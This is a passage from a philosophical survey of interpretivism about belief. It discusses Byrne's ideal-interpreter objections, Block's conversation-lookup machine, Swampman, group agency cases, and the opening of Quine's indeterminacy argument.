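Davidson and Dennett both connect what someone believes with what an interpreter would say they believe, so both accounts depend heavily on what the interpreter knows and how she works. Byrne stated the connection precisely enough to test it. He defines interpretivism as the claim that a person x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to ascribe that belief to x. He takes this claim to be a priori, meaning that we could establish it by thinking about what belief is, without studying any believers.

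Byrne describes such a view as making belief judgement-dependent, a term he takes from the philosopher Mark Johnston. A concept is judgement-dependent if we can know a priori that it applies to exactly the things that our best judgement would apply it to. Depth isn't judgement-dependent, because surveyors may always be right about how deep a lake is, but only because they have good sonar. Moral goodness is a better candidate, because many people doubt that there could be moral facts which even an ideally impartial human being would never recognise. Perhaps, then, a state of affairs is good if and only if such a person would judge it to be good.

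The claim becomes trivial if the ideal interpreter is defined as someone with whatever it takes to get people's beliefs right. A lake is forty metres deep if and only if a surveyor with whatever it takes to get depths right would say so, but we learn nothing about depth from that. The interpreter therefore has to start without being told what the subject believes. She also has to use judgement. If believing that snow is white were just being disposed to produce the words "snow is white", an interpreter who checked for that disposition would add nothing to the account.

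Byrne denies that the biconditional is an account of what belief consists in. A perfect chess umpire would announce check if and only if the king was in check, but the pieces put the king in check, and the umpire only reports it. A biconditional leaves open which side, if either, is more basic. Belief raises a further problem. To judge that a woman expects rain is itself to believe something, so the right-hand side presupposes facts about what interpreters believe. Many interpretivists want to make a stronger claim than Byrne's formula, namely that a person has her beliefs because she is interpretable in a certain way.

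### The onlooker and the scientist

Byrne calls Dennett's interpreter "the homely interpreter". She uses the methods we all use to work out what people think, whatever those methods are, but she never misapplies them or loses concentration. We can imagine her at home, watching films of the subject shot from every angle by hidden cameras. If people would count sweating or reddening ears as relevant, she knows about them too.

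Davidson's interpreter is the radical interpreter, who studies a stranger like Kurt as a scientist might. Byrne grants for the sake of argument that somebody could write down all her evidence, so that she could work in a laboratory without meeting Kurt. The homely interpreter couldn't work this way, because she uses our ordinary methods, which depend on seeing and hearing people. Similarly, someone who can recognise a beautiful painting when she sees it may be unable to judge its beauty from a list of its patches of colour.

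Because of this difference, the homely interpreter might be unable to interpret some strange believers. Imagine a man who gives off rays that confuse anyone who gets close enough to study him. Asking what she would say about him if there were no rays may not help, because it could be a law of nature in his world that certain beliefs produce the rays, so that without the rays he would believe different things. Other believers might be invisible, or so large that nobody could see more than a small part of them. If we give the interpreter extraordinary senses to deal with these cases, we have to allow that a subject could have them too. Such a subject might believe, on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching him. As soon as an interpreter started watching, he would notice and change his mind, so she could never discover that belief.

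Crispin Wright has suggested a wording that deals with the last case. On his version, if an interpreter were watching x, then x would believe that p if and only if she would ascribe that belief to him. She now has to be right only about what he would believe while she was watching. But the revised claim doesn't cover people whom nobody is interpreting, and it doesn't help with the rays. These examples are far-fetched, but Byrne is entitled to use them against a claim that is supposed to follow from the concept of belief. They don't threaten Davidson's interpreter, because she can stay in her laboratory.

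### The rabbit in the grass

In Byrne's next, more ordinary example, a woman walking in a forest glimpses a rabbit, motionless in long grass. She thinks "a rabbit" and goes back to pondering a philosophy book. She gives no sign of having seen it, and by the end of the walk she has forgotten it. At the time, though, she definitely believed there was a rabbit ahead.

An interpreter who knows only how the woman actually moved will see exactly what she would have seen if the woman had missed the rabbit. At best she will be undecided. She may well conclude that the woman had no such belief, especially if the woman later says, quite sincerely, that she saw no rabbits. Looking inside the woman's head needn't help either. Even if the interpreter found an image of a rabbit on the retina and a little bulb marked "rabbit" alight in the brain, it wouldn't be a priori that she could work out from these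 what the woman believed. (If we said that the belief simply was the lighting of the bulb, we would no longer need an interpreter.)

Byrne insists that the woman had the belief, because it could have affected what she did. Suppose she dislikes rabbits and likes to be helpful. If she had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, she would have told him where to look. We can compare her with a second walker who has the same character and makes the same movements but does not notice the rabbit.

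| Circumstance | The walker who saw the rabbit | The walker who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speaks to her, as in fact happens | Walks on | Walks on |
| A hunter stops her a moment later and asks about rabbits | Tells him where to look | Says she has seen none |
| A friend asks at the end of the walk | Says she saw none | Says she saw none |

The walkers actually behave in the same way, and once the first has forgotten, they would also say the same things. But they differ in what they would have told the hunter. An interpreter who knows about these dispositions can ascribe the belief to the right walker.

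Byrne accepts that the interpreter would need this knowledge but doubts that an interpretivist can supply it. The interpretivist would have to say which hypothetical circumstances count, and describe what would happen in them without mentioning beliefs. But if the hunter asks while the rabbit is still in view, the second walker may look round and see it, so that his question gives her the belief it was meant to test for. To exclude cases like this, we seem to need to say that the question mustn't change what she believes.

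He also argues that an interpreter with all this knowledge is no longer an idealised version of any real person. An observant friend or an anthropologist may know that the woman would help a hunter, but not that she noticed this particular rabbit. If the case for interpretivism is that careful observers like these must be able to discover what someone believes, the rabbit example refutes it. I find this convincing. An interpretivist can still appeal to everything the woman would have done, but then needs another reason to think that this settles what she believed.

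### Learning the subject's language

The interpreter also has to understand what her subjects say. We can't just assume she knows their language, because then she would already know a good deal about their beliefs. But an idealised English speaker placed in China with only everyday methods of interpretation might never learn Chinese.

Davidson gave his interpreter methods designed for this task, and he thought they must succeed because meaning is publicly available. Byrne replies that even if every language must be learnable from some speaker, it doesn't follow that we could learn it from every speaker. A man who hardly ever talks can still speak perfect German. The interpreter would do better if she knew how he would answer every possible question, but no observer has that knowledge either.

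Byrne also rejects the weaker claim that the interpreter may miss some beliefs but is right about those she ascribes. In his example, a man looks at a cup in good light, says that there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready. It seems obvious what he believes, but he may think the cup is a clever illusion and be playing along so that the trickster won't know. To rule this out, the interpreter would have to know what he would do in other circumstances, as she did with the rabbit.

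All of these objections concern what an interpreter could find out. Byrne explicitly sets aside supervenient behaviourism, the separate claim that two subjects can't differ in their mental states unless they also differ in their behavioural dispositions. The two walkers aren't a counterexample to this claim, since they would have answered the hunter differently, and the man with the rays isn't one either, since he may have distinctive dispositions that nobody can study. So if Byrne is right, we should stop saying that an ideal observer could always tell what people believe, but behaviour, in the broad sense that includes dispositions, might still settle what they believe.

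### The best interpretation without an interpreter

Some philosophers therefore drop the interpreter. On their view, a person has the attitudes that the best interpretation ascribes to her, whether or not anyone could arrive at it. Lewis's constraints on Karl's beliefs and desires already required no interpreter. An interpretation of an invisible believer can be the best one even if nobody sees him, and the same is true of a silent man whose German nobody learns.

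*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* supports this move with the example of bees, which see ultraviolet colours that we can't. It would be silly to deny that they see these colours just because we don't. We use optics to find out what a creature can see, and once an interpretation can draw on optics, it is hard to find a principled reason to exclude any other knowledge. The facts that help to explain behaviour needn't be observable, even if all the behaviour is.

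Slors (2015), in *Interpretivism and the Meaning of Mental State Ascriptions*, also removes the observer but keeps the focus on behaviour. If we say John believes that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, we commit ourselves to predictions about what he would do, such as pointing to Amsterdam when somebody shows him a map and asks for the capital. Slors holds that these predictions are objectively correct or incorrect, though we may never find out which. He treats explanations of past behaviour the same way. When we say a man acted out of jealousy, we imply that he was in a state that would have led him to do certain other things in other circumstances.

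If nobody has to do the interpreting, something other than our purposes must make one interpretation better than another. A lion's interests differ from ours, and an interpretation of the lion should reflect what matters to the lion. The paper on the interpreter's role draws on John Hawthorne's point that anyone who cares whether there is water in the valley thereby cares whether it is true that there is water in the valley. Every agent has this interest in truth, so we can interpret the lion in terms of whether its beliefs are true without favouring peculiarly human interests. This may explain why we should interpret creatures as having beliefs that can be true or false, but the choice between particular interpretations depends mostly on other principles, such as Lewis's.

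Byrne wouldn't call the resulting view interpretivism, just as he doesn't call Lewis's view that. This seems a minor drawback. The view is immune to Byrne's objections, and it still conflicts with realism if an interpretation is the best one because of how well it makes sense of a creature's dispositions.

### Mölder's canonical ascriptions

Other interpretivists want to keep belief tied to how people actually interpret one another. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko raises a dilemma for them, which he credits to Byrne. If the facts about belief depend on the judgements of ordinary interpreters, those interpreters can never be wrong. If the facts depend on the judgements of an ideal interpreter, she knows so much that her judgements have little to do with what people actually say.

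Bruno Mölder, a philosopher at the University of Tartu, had tried to find a standard between these extremes in *Mind Ascribed* (2010). His ascription theory holds that people have the mental states that are canonically ascribable to them. A canonical ascription comes close to fitting all the relevant information together as coherently as possible, and it wouldn't need revising if somebody actually made it. According to Jackman (2017), in *Interpretivism and “Canonical” Ascriptions*, Mölder recognises four sources of information:

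- the person's behaviour,
- the stimuli that affect her,
- her background, including her history, dispositions and language, and
- the other mental states that we can ascribe to her.

Dispositions are on this list, so on this theory we can credit the first walker with her belief about the rabbit. We can also make mistakes. If we rely on what she told us at the end of her walk and say that she saw nothing, we have overlooked something relevant and our ascription isn't canonical.

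Mölder sets the standard for ascribers below perfection. *Mind Re-ascribed* (Mölder 2018) explains that an ideal ascriber would know every relevant fact and weigh them all perfectly, which no human being could do, so our own ascriptions would agree with hers only by luck. Jackman had objected that we can say something true without having reached it in the ideal way. I think he is right. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill correctly agrees with a perfect calculator, and if he adds carefully, it is no accident. Jackman prefers Mölder's standard for a different reason, that there may be no perfectly coherent interpretation for an ideal ascriber to find. We have no complete set of rules for what counts as rational, so "maximally coherent" may not pick out a single set of beliefs.

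### Boulders and beliefs

Posłajko accepts that Mölder escapes the dilemma, but complains that he does so by giving up what was distinctive about interpretivism. Mölder is a deflationist about mental states, meaning he thinks it takes very little for them to exist. On his view, for a woman to have the property of believing that it will rain is just for the words "believes that it will rain" to apply to her. He compares such properties to shadows cast by our concepts. Posłajko, who holds that beliefs exist in this thin sense but aren't real in a more substantial one, doesn't object to this. But he sees no need to add that beliefs depend on interpretation.

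Posłajko makes the point with boulders. A boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across. We chose that limit, and boulders, unlike gold, aren't a natural kind. A deflationist can say that boulders exist because some rocks meet the conditions for the word "boulder". It doesn't follow that our classifying rocks makes them boulders. Posłajko asks why, if beliefs exist in the same way, we should think they depend on interpretation any more than boulders do.

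Mölder answers in *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation* that we should distinguish setting the conditions for using a word from finding that something meets them. Once we have agreed what "25.6 centimetres" means, we can use a tape measure to check whether something is that long. We have nothing like a tape measure for beliefs. In each new case, somebody has to fit together what a person did, what she could see and what else she thinks, and no one can write down a complete procedure for this. Mölder concludes that applying the word "believes" correctly already involves interpretation.

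As it stands, this shows only that ascribing beliefs takes skill. Diagnosing an illness can also take skill that no one can reduce to rules, but the patient has the illness regardless of how a good doctor would weigh the symptoms. To conclude that having a belief depends on how a good interpreter would weigh the evidence, Mölder also needs the claim, which he accepts, that belief has no hidden nature, like the virus in polio, that could prove the best weighing wrong. Untidiness is a better comparison for his purposes. No instrument measures it, and no hidden property of a room could make it untidy when every sensible judge would find it neat. But Fodor would reject the claim that belief has no hidden nature, since that claim is what separates Mölder from the realist.

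Posłajko also asked whether the mere possibility of an interpretation is substantial enough for anything to depend on. Mölder replies that having a belief, as he understands it, isn't substantial either. If someone has a belief just when a certain description applies to them, then being correctly describable in that way is enough.

Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, avoids Posłajko's dilemma in a different way. He says that attitudes depend on the models people use to interpret one another, not on the judgements they reach. George, for example, pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She has heard him denounce factory farming and seen him turn down meat, so she judges that he thinks eating meat is wrong. But her model of someone with that belief includes avoiding burgers when alone and being sincere about farming, and George doesn't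 fit it. Her judgement is therefore false by her own model, even though she is an ordinary interpreter rather than an idealised one.

Curry has shown how ordinary interpreters can make mistakes, but his view makes belief relative to whoever is interpreting. He thinks models vary between cultures and perhaps between individuals. If Nadia's model of the belief requires never eating meat, while her brother's allows an occasional lapse, a man who eats bacon every Christmas lacks the belief relative to her and may have it relative to him. That may be acceptable for vague cases like this one, but it would be much less plausible if two competent people could have models that differed on whether the woman in the forest noticed the rabbit.

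### Who interprets the interpreter?

Only something with a mind can interpret anyone. If a woman believes it will rain because an interpreter thinks she does, we can ask what makes it true that the interpreter thinks so. If the answer is a second interpreter, we need a third to interpret the second, and so on.

Most interpretivists require only possible interpreters, which avoids the absurdity of an endless series of actual ones. But Davidson sometimes required actual interpreters, and argued in a 1992 paper that nobody could be interpretable unless somebody actually interpreted them. When a child says "table", her response has many causes, including the table and events on her skin. Davidson thought that her word is about the table because the table also causes another person's response to her, and that nothing would settle which cause a creature entirely on its own was responding to. Byrne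 objects that, on this view, if nobody ever overheard him say "chair", nothing would settle what he meant by it. Davidson could reply that anyone listening would have taken Byrne to mean chairs, but then he would no longer be requiring an actual interpreter.

Appealing to possible interpreters avoids a vicious regress, but the account is still circular, because it explains belief by what somebody would believe. Byrne can accept this because he takes interpretivism to say only that two sorts of fact always go together. The circularity is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to say what belief consists in. The philosopher Robbie Williams objects that if each person's beliefs depended on someone else's projects and beliefs, we would have "a morass of circularities". He concludes that Dennett must have been describing how we ascribe beliefs, not what beliefs are.

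Tadeusz Zawidzki defends Dennett by saying that "the intentional stance is recursively applicable". Developmental psychologists can pick out creatures that interpret others, and we can use these creatures to specify which patterns of behaviour we mean when we talk about beliefs. The interpreters' own behaviour shows patterns of the same sort, which other interpreters could detect, so we need only patterns and dispositions throughout. This stops the regress as long as a pattern can exist before anyone detects it. But then the interpreter only helps to identify which patterns count as beliefs, and the woman's own dispositions determine whether she has them.

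Curry can't say quite the same, because he requires an actual interpreter with an actual model. Some philosophers have objected that human beings must have had beliefs before they could evolve the ability to interpret each other. He replies that when we picture those early people as believers, we are applying our own models to them, and relative to our models they did have beliefs. If we set our models aside, he thinks we can perfectly well imagine that they had only dispositions, which became beliefs once people began interpreting one another. I find that hard to accept. If one of them went back to a stream because she had drunk there the day before, nothing about her or her journey changed when her descendants learned to explain it.

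## Cases with the same behaviour and a different inside

Byrne's objections left open whether a creature's behavioural dispositions together determine what it believes. To show that they don't, some philosophers have described things that would behave just like thinking people but have the wrong insides or the wrong past. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gave the best-known example, a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply.

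### A machine that looks everything up

Block argued against a behaviourist account of intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. The account grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block didn't want to rely on judges, because people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore improved the account on the behaviourist's behalf, so that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

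This version escapes the older objections to behaviourism. An intelligent person can act stupid, but she still has the capacity to answer sensibly. Someone can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block set out to describe something unintelligent that could do this.

Two people taking turns at typing could produce only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. A large, well-funded team could in principle list every conversation in which the second party always says something sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They then record all the listed conversations on tape and give the tape to a simple machine.

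Suppose the interrogator types "Is it raining where you are?" The machine finds all the strings that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, which might be "It was when I hung out the washing." The interrogator then asks why anyone would hang out washing in the rain. The machine finds the strings that begin with these three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a tree, in which each remark the interrogator could make leads to one reply, and each reply branches into all the remarks he could make next.

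Even short conversations would need an enormous tape. If there were only 50 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, the number of conversations would be

$$50^{20}\approx 9.5\times 10^{33},$$

or about $10^{34}$. A team that recorded a billion of them every second would need about twenty million times the present age of the universe. The tree is much smaller, because the machine has only one reply at each of its ten turns, which leaves $50^{10}$ conversations, or about $10^{17}$. But a real interrogator could type far more than 50 different things. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's test takes a hundred of them. This gives $10^{1500}$ strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing them as a tree would reduce the exponent to 750, which is still hopeless. (Language models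 can't work by storing every possible conversation, for the same reason.)

Block says his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the tape. He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Once we know his method, we stop treating his games as evidence of his intelligence.

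However, Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because it borrows from its programmers. He says in a note that it would be just as unintelligent if the tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He can't say exactly what richer processing would involve, though he suggests that it might include learning and general principles for solving problems. He thinks he can do without a full account, just as we could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive without having a better one. He also doesn't require thinkers to resemble us, and would still call Martians intelligent if we found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours.

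Block argues that a robot could produce behaviour other than conversation in the same way. If a creature's eyes send its brain pictures made up of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper, only finitely many series of pictures are possible in a given time. Programmers could therefore, in principle, store a suitable movement for each series. The resulting robot would take an umbrella whenever a sensible person would, but it would do so by looking up the movement on its tape.

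This robot is awkward for functionalists too, because it may satisfy the Ramsey sentence for the belief that it is raining. Only the robot's place in the tree changes, but we could group all the places from which it would go on to behave like someone who believes that it is raining, and count being at any of them as a single state. Rain would put the robot into this state, and the state would lead to the right behaviour. A functionalist who agrees with Block has to reply that this "state" is only a list of places with nothing in common except what the robot does next. That reply seems reasonable, but it requires an account of what makes something a genuine inner state, which the Ramsey sentence doesn't supply.

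### What interpretivists can say about the machine

Block argues that the machine matters even if nobody could ever build it. A claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, so a coherent description of an exception refutes it. Cameron agrees, although she defends interpretivism. Interpretivists say that our concept of thought is independent of what goes on inside a thinker, so it would be odd if the concept depended on which insides the laws of physics allow. Block adds that if matter were infinitely divisible, the whole tape might fit inside a head, and that people in such a world could have the same psychology as we do.

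The machine's impossibility makes behaviour better evidence. Since nothing in our world could store all those replies, an hour of sensible conversation on unpredictable subjects shows that something more than a lookup table is producing it. But realists already accept that behaviour is good evidence of what is inside. The interpretivist needs to show that behaviour determines who has a mind, and the limits on storage don't help with that.

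Another reply is that the machine's conversation isn't open-ended. A person can keep talking after the hour is over, but the machine has no stored replies left. Block points out that the programmers could prepare for a test of any length, and that human conversation has limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. One might object that people stop only because they die or their memories fail, whereas the machine stops because of how it works. Block accepts this. But to state the difference, we have to separate a person's ability to handle language from her memory and motivation, and imagine improving some of these while leaving the others alone, which means referring to her inner mechanisms as well as her behaviour.

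The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami looks for a difference in the machine's history instead. In *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano hides beneath Roxane's balcony and whispers poetic lines for Christian to repeat to her. Anyone who knew this would stop thinking of Christian as a poet. Ben-Yami argues that an interpreter who knew where the machine's answers came from would likewise see that it had no intellectual capacities of its own. Cameron replies that Christian needs Cyrano throughout the conversation, while the machine's programmers can leave before it begins, because the machine's capacity to respond is fairly stable once it exists. The machine would have talked nonsense if they had recorded nonsense, but any thinker will have trouble responding sensibly if something is wrong with whatever supports her thinking.

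Cameron concludes that interpretivists should accept that the robot thinks and explain why so many people find this hard to believe. She takes one explanation from the philosopher William Child. When we imagine something using a table of answers, we tend to picture a person consulting it, such as someone who has memorised replies in Chinese without understanding them. That person would know she was only looking things up, but the robot needn't be aware of its tape, any more than the woman with the umbrella is aware of her neurons.

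Dennett also accepts the machine as a thinker, though his argument is less convincing. He supposes that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night composing retorts to things people were likely to say. We would still think Wilde intelligent, and Dennett suggests that Block's machine likewise does its thinking "at a strange time". Cameron asks whose thinking this is supposed to be. The robot might watch a football match and say that the referee is a joke, but the programmers had no such thought about that referee. Unlike Wilde, the robot doesn't remember preparing the remark.

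Child's explanation is better, but it only partly answers Block, who objects that the processing is too simple, whether or not the robot is aware of it. The interpretivist has to insist that simplicity doesn't matter when the behaviour is right. This view isn't absurd. Cameron points out that people have often denied that others unlike themselves had minds, and that years of the robot's jokes, advice and spiteful remarks might change our views about it. A realist can reply that our views might change only because we had stopped thinking about the tape.

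An interpretivist who can't accept that the robot thinks could add a rule against insides like these. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, held that an intelligent system must prevent an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. In response to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference, Dennett used this idea to propose that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly in a way that averts the explosion. Block's machine would not qualify, because each extra turn of conversation multiplies the number of strings it has to store.

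As Block says, this concedes the point at issue. The new rule excludes a way of producing behaviour, so it allows that two systems could share every disposition though only one could think. The interpretivist can no longer say that a thinker's inside matters only because of the behaviour it produces. But the concession is limited, since the rule doesn't require sentences in the head or a separate inner state for each belief, and an interpretivist could still hold that behaviour settles what a system believes once it has passed the test.

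Block also doubts that the rule would work. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a pared-down version of his machine might pass by using a small vocabulary and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might fail, since our own methods may work only because the problems we tackle are short. He then imagines a computer that works out what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so there need be no explosion, but Block thinks it would merely be simulating thought. He admits that he has only sketched an argument for this conclusion, which is much less obvious than his verdict on the tape.

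### A body run from Mars

Christopher Peacocke, in *Sense and Content* (1983), used a similar example against Dennett. He imagines a human body with no brain, whose nerves are linked by radio to a computer on Mars. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite list of conditionals, which specify what a typical human being would do given any past history and any present stimulation. The body therefore behaves like an ordinary person, and we could predict it from the intentional stance as well as we can predict anyone. Peacocke says the body has no attitudes and is "just a Martian marionette". He argues that nothing in the body or the computer is related in the way everyday psychology takes beliefs, memories, experiences and intentions to be related.

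Byrne considers this verdict debatable. He suggests shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the body. This ought to make no difference to whether the body has a mind, but without the scheming Martians and the radio link, the body no longer seems so much like a puppet. Byrne adds that it would be a problem if the Martians' intentions did matter, because an interpreter would then have to know whether the Martians could think before she could decide whether the body could. The Martians might themselves be marionettes controlled from Venus, and the Venusians might be controlled from Pluto.

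Dennett treats the case in much the same way. If the computer controls only this body, he says, we have found a person whose brain is in an unusual place. If a single program coordinates many bodies for its own purposes, we should ascribe the beliefs and desires to the program.

Once the computer is inside the skull, Peacocke's example is very close to Block's robot, since a stored list still produces the behaviour. It is therefore hard to see how it could be a stronger objection. Peacocke himself accepts that a real brain could think while controlling its body by radio, so his objection doesn't depend on the computer's distance from the body. Interpretivists who agree with him about the marionette could let the interpreter look inside, but then behaviour alone would no longer settle whether the marionette has beliefs. Byrne's version of interpretivism allows this, because the interpreter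 may know any inner facts that would show that someone has no beliefs.

### A man with no past

Davidson imagined a being whose inside is the same as a thinking person's. Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of Davidson. This Swampman could carry on with Davidson's life, and Davidson's friends would notice nothing. Davidson still denied that Swampman would have thoughts. He held that what our thoughts are about depends partly on the things we have dealt with, and Swampman has never dealt with any of the people or objects he seems to talk about.

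Swampman is more of a problem for some realists than for Dennett. By Dennett's test, Swampman has beliefs from the start, because we can predict him just as well as we could have predicted Davidson. A realist who thinks that a person's present inner states settle what he believes can say the same. So can Fodor, if the same laws connect rain to Swampman's inner symbols as to Davidson's. But realists like Millikan, who explain content by the past uses of inner states, have to say that Swampman has no beliefs yet. If he sees black clouds and takes an umbrella, the state that makes him take it is exactly like the one Davidson would have been in, but on their view it isn't about rain, because it has no history.

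If lightning produced a perfect copy of a ten-pound note, it would not be a real banknote, because no bank had issued it. A realist could say that a perfect copy of a belief can likewise fail to be a belief. But realists also say that the woman took her umbrella because of her belief, and in Swampman the same sort of brain state has the same effect without being a belief. A realist who accepts this can't object to interpretivism just because it lets facts outside a person's present inner states help determine what he believes, since her own theory does that too.

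Cameron suspects that Davidson was wrong about Swampman, and asks how long Swampman is supposed to go without thoughts. After a few years in town, he would have dealt with plenty of tables and people. Cameron could find no answer from Davidson on whether Swampman would have thoughts by then.

Child suggested that interpretivists might use history to exclude Block's robot as well, since it has never encountered the things it seems to think about. But its programmers had encountered them, which gives the robot at least an indirect connection to them. They could also design the robot to behave like a child, so that it began to talk about trees only after it had seen some. Peacocke's body could grow up from infancy in the same way. If the robot and the body still don't think, the reason must be what is inside them.

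### Two committees with the same members

So far the examples are all fantastic, and it is hard to know how far to trust our reactions to them. Committees are much more familiar, and their members can tell us what went on inside them. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, uses a pair of committees to argue for functionalism over interpretivism. He begins with a principle for each theory:

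- For the functionalist, something has propositional attitudes if and only if it has states that play the right causal roles.
- For the interpretivist, something has propositional attitudes if and only if an idealised interpreter would successfully predict its behaviour by ascribing them from the intentional stance.

Strohmaier finds the interpretivist view in *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, and in Deborah Tollefsen's *Groups as Agents* (2015).

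List and Pettit describe a robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. We can predict its behaviour by saying that it wants the cylinders to stand and notices when one has fallen. They hold that "the performance itself should dictate the representations and motivations we ascribe to the agent", though they accept that a system's make-up, whether neural or electronic, can be indirect evidence of how it will perform. Tollefsen similarly takes attitudes to be dispositional states of whole systems, not internal states. She says we can ignore what individual managers do when predicting how the Ford Motor Company will respond to a rise in petrol prices.

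Neither book treats every collection of people as an agent. We could predict some of what humanity does by supposing that it intends to warm the planet, but it also closes coal plants, which conflicts with that intention. List and Pettit require an agent's attitudes to respond to the facts and fit together, and its actions to follow from them. Tollefsen adds that an agent must use language that we can interpret.

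Interpretivists about groups also need to say which events belong to a group's outer behaviour. With a person, we can draw the line roughly at the skull, but groups don't have skulls. Strohmaier proposes that something a member does is outer behaviour of the group if and only if it engages with something outside the group. When a library team puts books back on the shelves, this is outer behaviour, because the books aren't part of the team. When the members discuss among themselves where the books should go, it is part of the group's inner workings. (Disturbing the air by talking doesn't count as engaging with it.)

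Suppose a philosophy department fills each of its committees by drawing five names from an urn, then puts the names back. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee end up with the same five members. They are still two committees, because they have different duties, but whatever one outwardly does, the other does too. Acting as the teaching committee, the members decide to play a prank by hiding alarm clocks that will disrupt lectures. The public engagement committee also hides the clocks, in the sense that its members do, but it didn't intend the prank, and nothing about how they hide the clocks reveals this difference.

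Interpretivists can solve this by appealing to dispositions. If the department threatened to fire the culprits, the culprits would explain that it was the teaching committee's idea. Strohmaier therefore changes the example so that neither committee has a chance to explain. Under a university rule, each committee can dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint meeting, one member announces that they will toss a coin to decide what each committee intends.

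| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The teaching committee intends to dissolve | Itself | The public engagement committee |
| The public engagement committee intends to dissolve | Itself | The teaching committee |
| Result | Both committees end | Both committees end |

Neither committee could have said what it would intend before the coin landed heads, and neither exists afterwards. But the five people who were there know that each committee intended to dissolve itself. Strohmaier concludes that the committees had definite intentions which their outer behaviour and dispositions couldn't determine.

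A functionalist can take account of the facts about the meeting that seem relevant. Strohmaier suggests that a group's intention might need a causal connection to the group's representation of itself. The members understood one intention as the teaching committee's and the other as the public engagement committee's, and this could provide the connection. He doesn't develop the suggestion in detail, and he accepts that a functionalist would need independent reasons for requiring such a connection.

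He considers several replies interpretivists might make. They could deny that there were two groups, but most philosophers who write about groups think that distinct groups can share all their members, and the committees' different duties support this. They could say that there was no fact about who intended what, but the members remember how the coin landed and what they had agreed it would mean. They could also deny that such committees have intentions at all. Mölder excludes Peacocke's marionette on the ground that everyday psychology doesn't apply to things with empty heads, but philosophy committees are ordinary, even if this dissolution rule is unusual. If these committees don't count as agents, List, Pettit and Tollefsen may have to accept that very few groups do.

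Alternatively, interpretivists could count the discussion at the meeting as behaviour, since an outsider could overhear and understand it, unlike the firing of neurons. But Strohmaier thinks this would leave too little difference between interpretivism and functionalism. It would also be hard to reconcile with Tollefsen's advice to ignore what goes on among the managers at Ford.

A better reply defends the appeal to dispositions. Strohmaier counts only dispositions that the committees could actually display, and they can't display anything once they no longer exist. This seems too strict when applied to people. Suppose a woman decides to bring in the washing and drops dead at that moment. She still made the decision, and an interpretivist can say so, because she would have gone to the door if she had lived a little longer. Similarly, if the university's rule had taken effect a minute later,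 someone could have asked the teaching committee what it intended. After heads, the members would have answered that it intended to dissolve itself, and after tails they would have given a different answer.

Strohmaier might object that we know this only because we know what the members remember, which is part of the committees' inner workings. But interpretivists deny only that inner workings make a difference to what someone believes or intends beyond the dispositions they produce. They have never denied that we can learn about dispositions by studying inner workings. The reply does raise a problem for Tollefsen and for List and Pettit, because it relies on dispositions that no interpreter could have observed. This is less of a problem for someone who has dropped the interpreter from the account and asks only which interpretation best fits a system's dispositions.

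List and Pettit could also move closer to functionalism. They already describe their account as functionalist in a broad sense, and Pettit has since written that an agent like the robot must change in response to what it perceives, and that its changed state must then shape its behaviour. This requirement concerns what happens inside the agent, but it is not demanding. Block's robot would meet it, since everything it sees moves it to a new place in the tree, and that place determines what it does next.

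## Whether more than one interpretation can fit all the behaviour

Suppose an interpreter knew everything a woman would do in every possible situation, and found two sets of beliefs and desires that explained all of it equally well. According to the first set, she thinks rain is as likely as not. According to the second, she thinks rain is unlikely but dreads it more than the first set implies. A realist will say that at most one of these sets describes the states in her head, but that we can't tell which from her behaviour alone, a problem called underdetermination.

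The interpretivist can't say this, because he thinks an interpretation is correct only if it makes the best sense of what the woman would do. If two interpretations tie, neither is the one true account of her mind, and this is called indeterminacy. Similarly, if two roads to the coast are the same length and shorter than all the others, more surveying won't help us find out which is really the shortest.

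### Rabbits and thermometers

The best-known argument for indeterminacy comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who taught Davidson. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist later asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and finds that people agree only when a rabbit is in view, so he translates the word as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so people's answers fit those translations too. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

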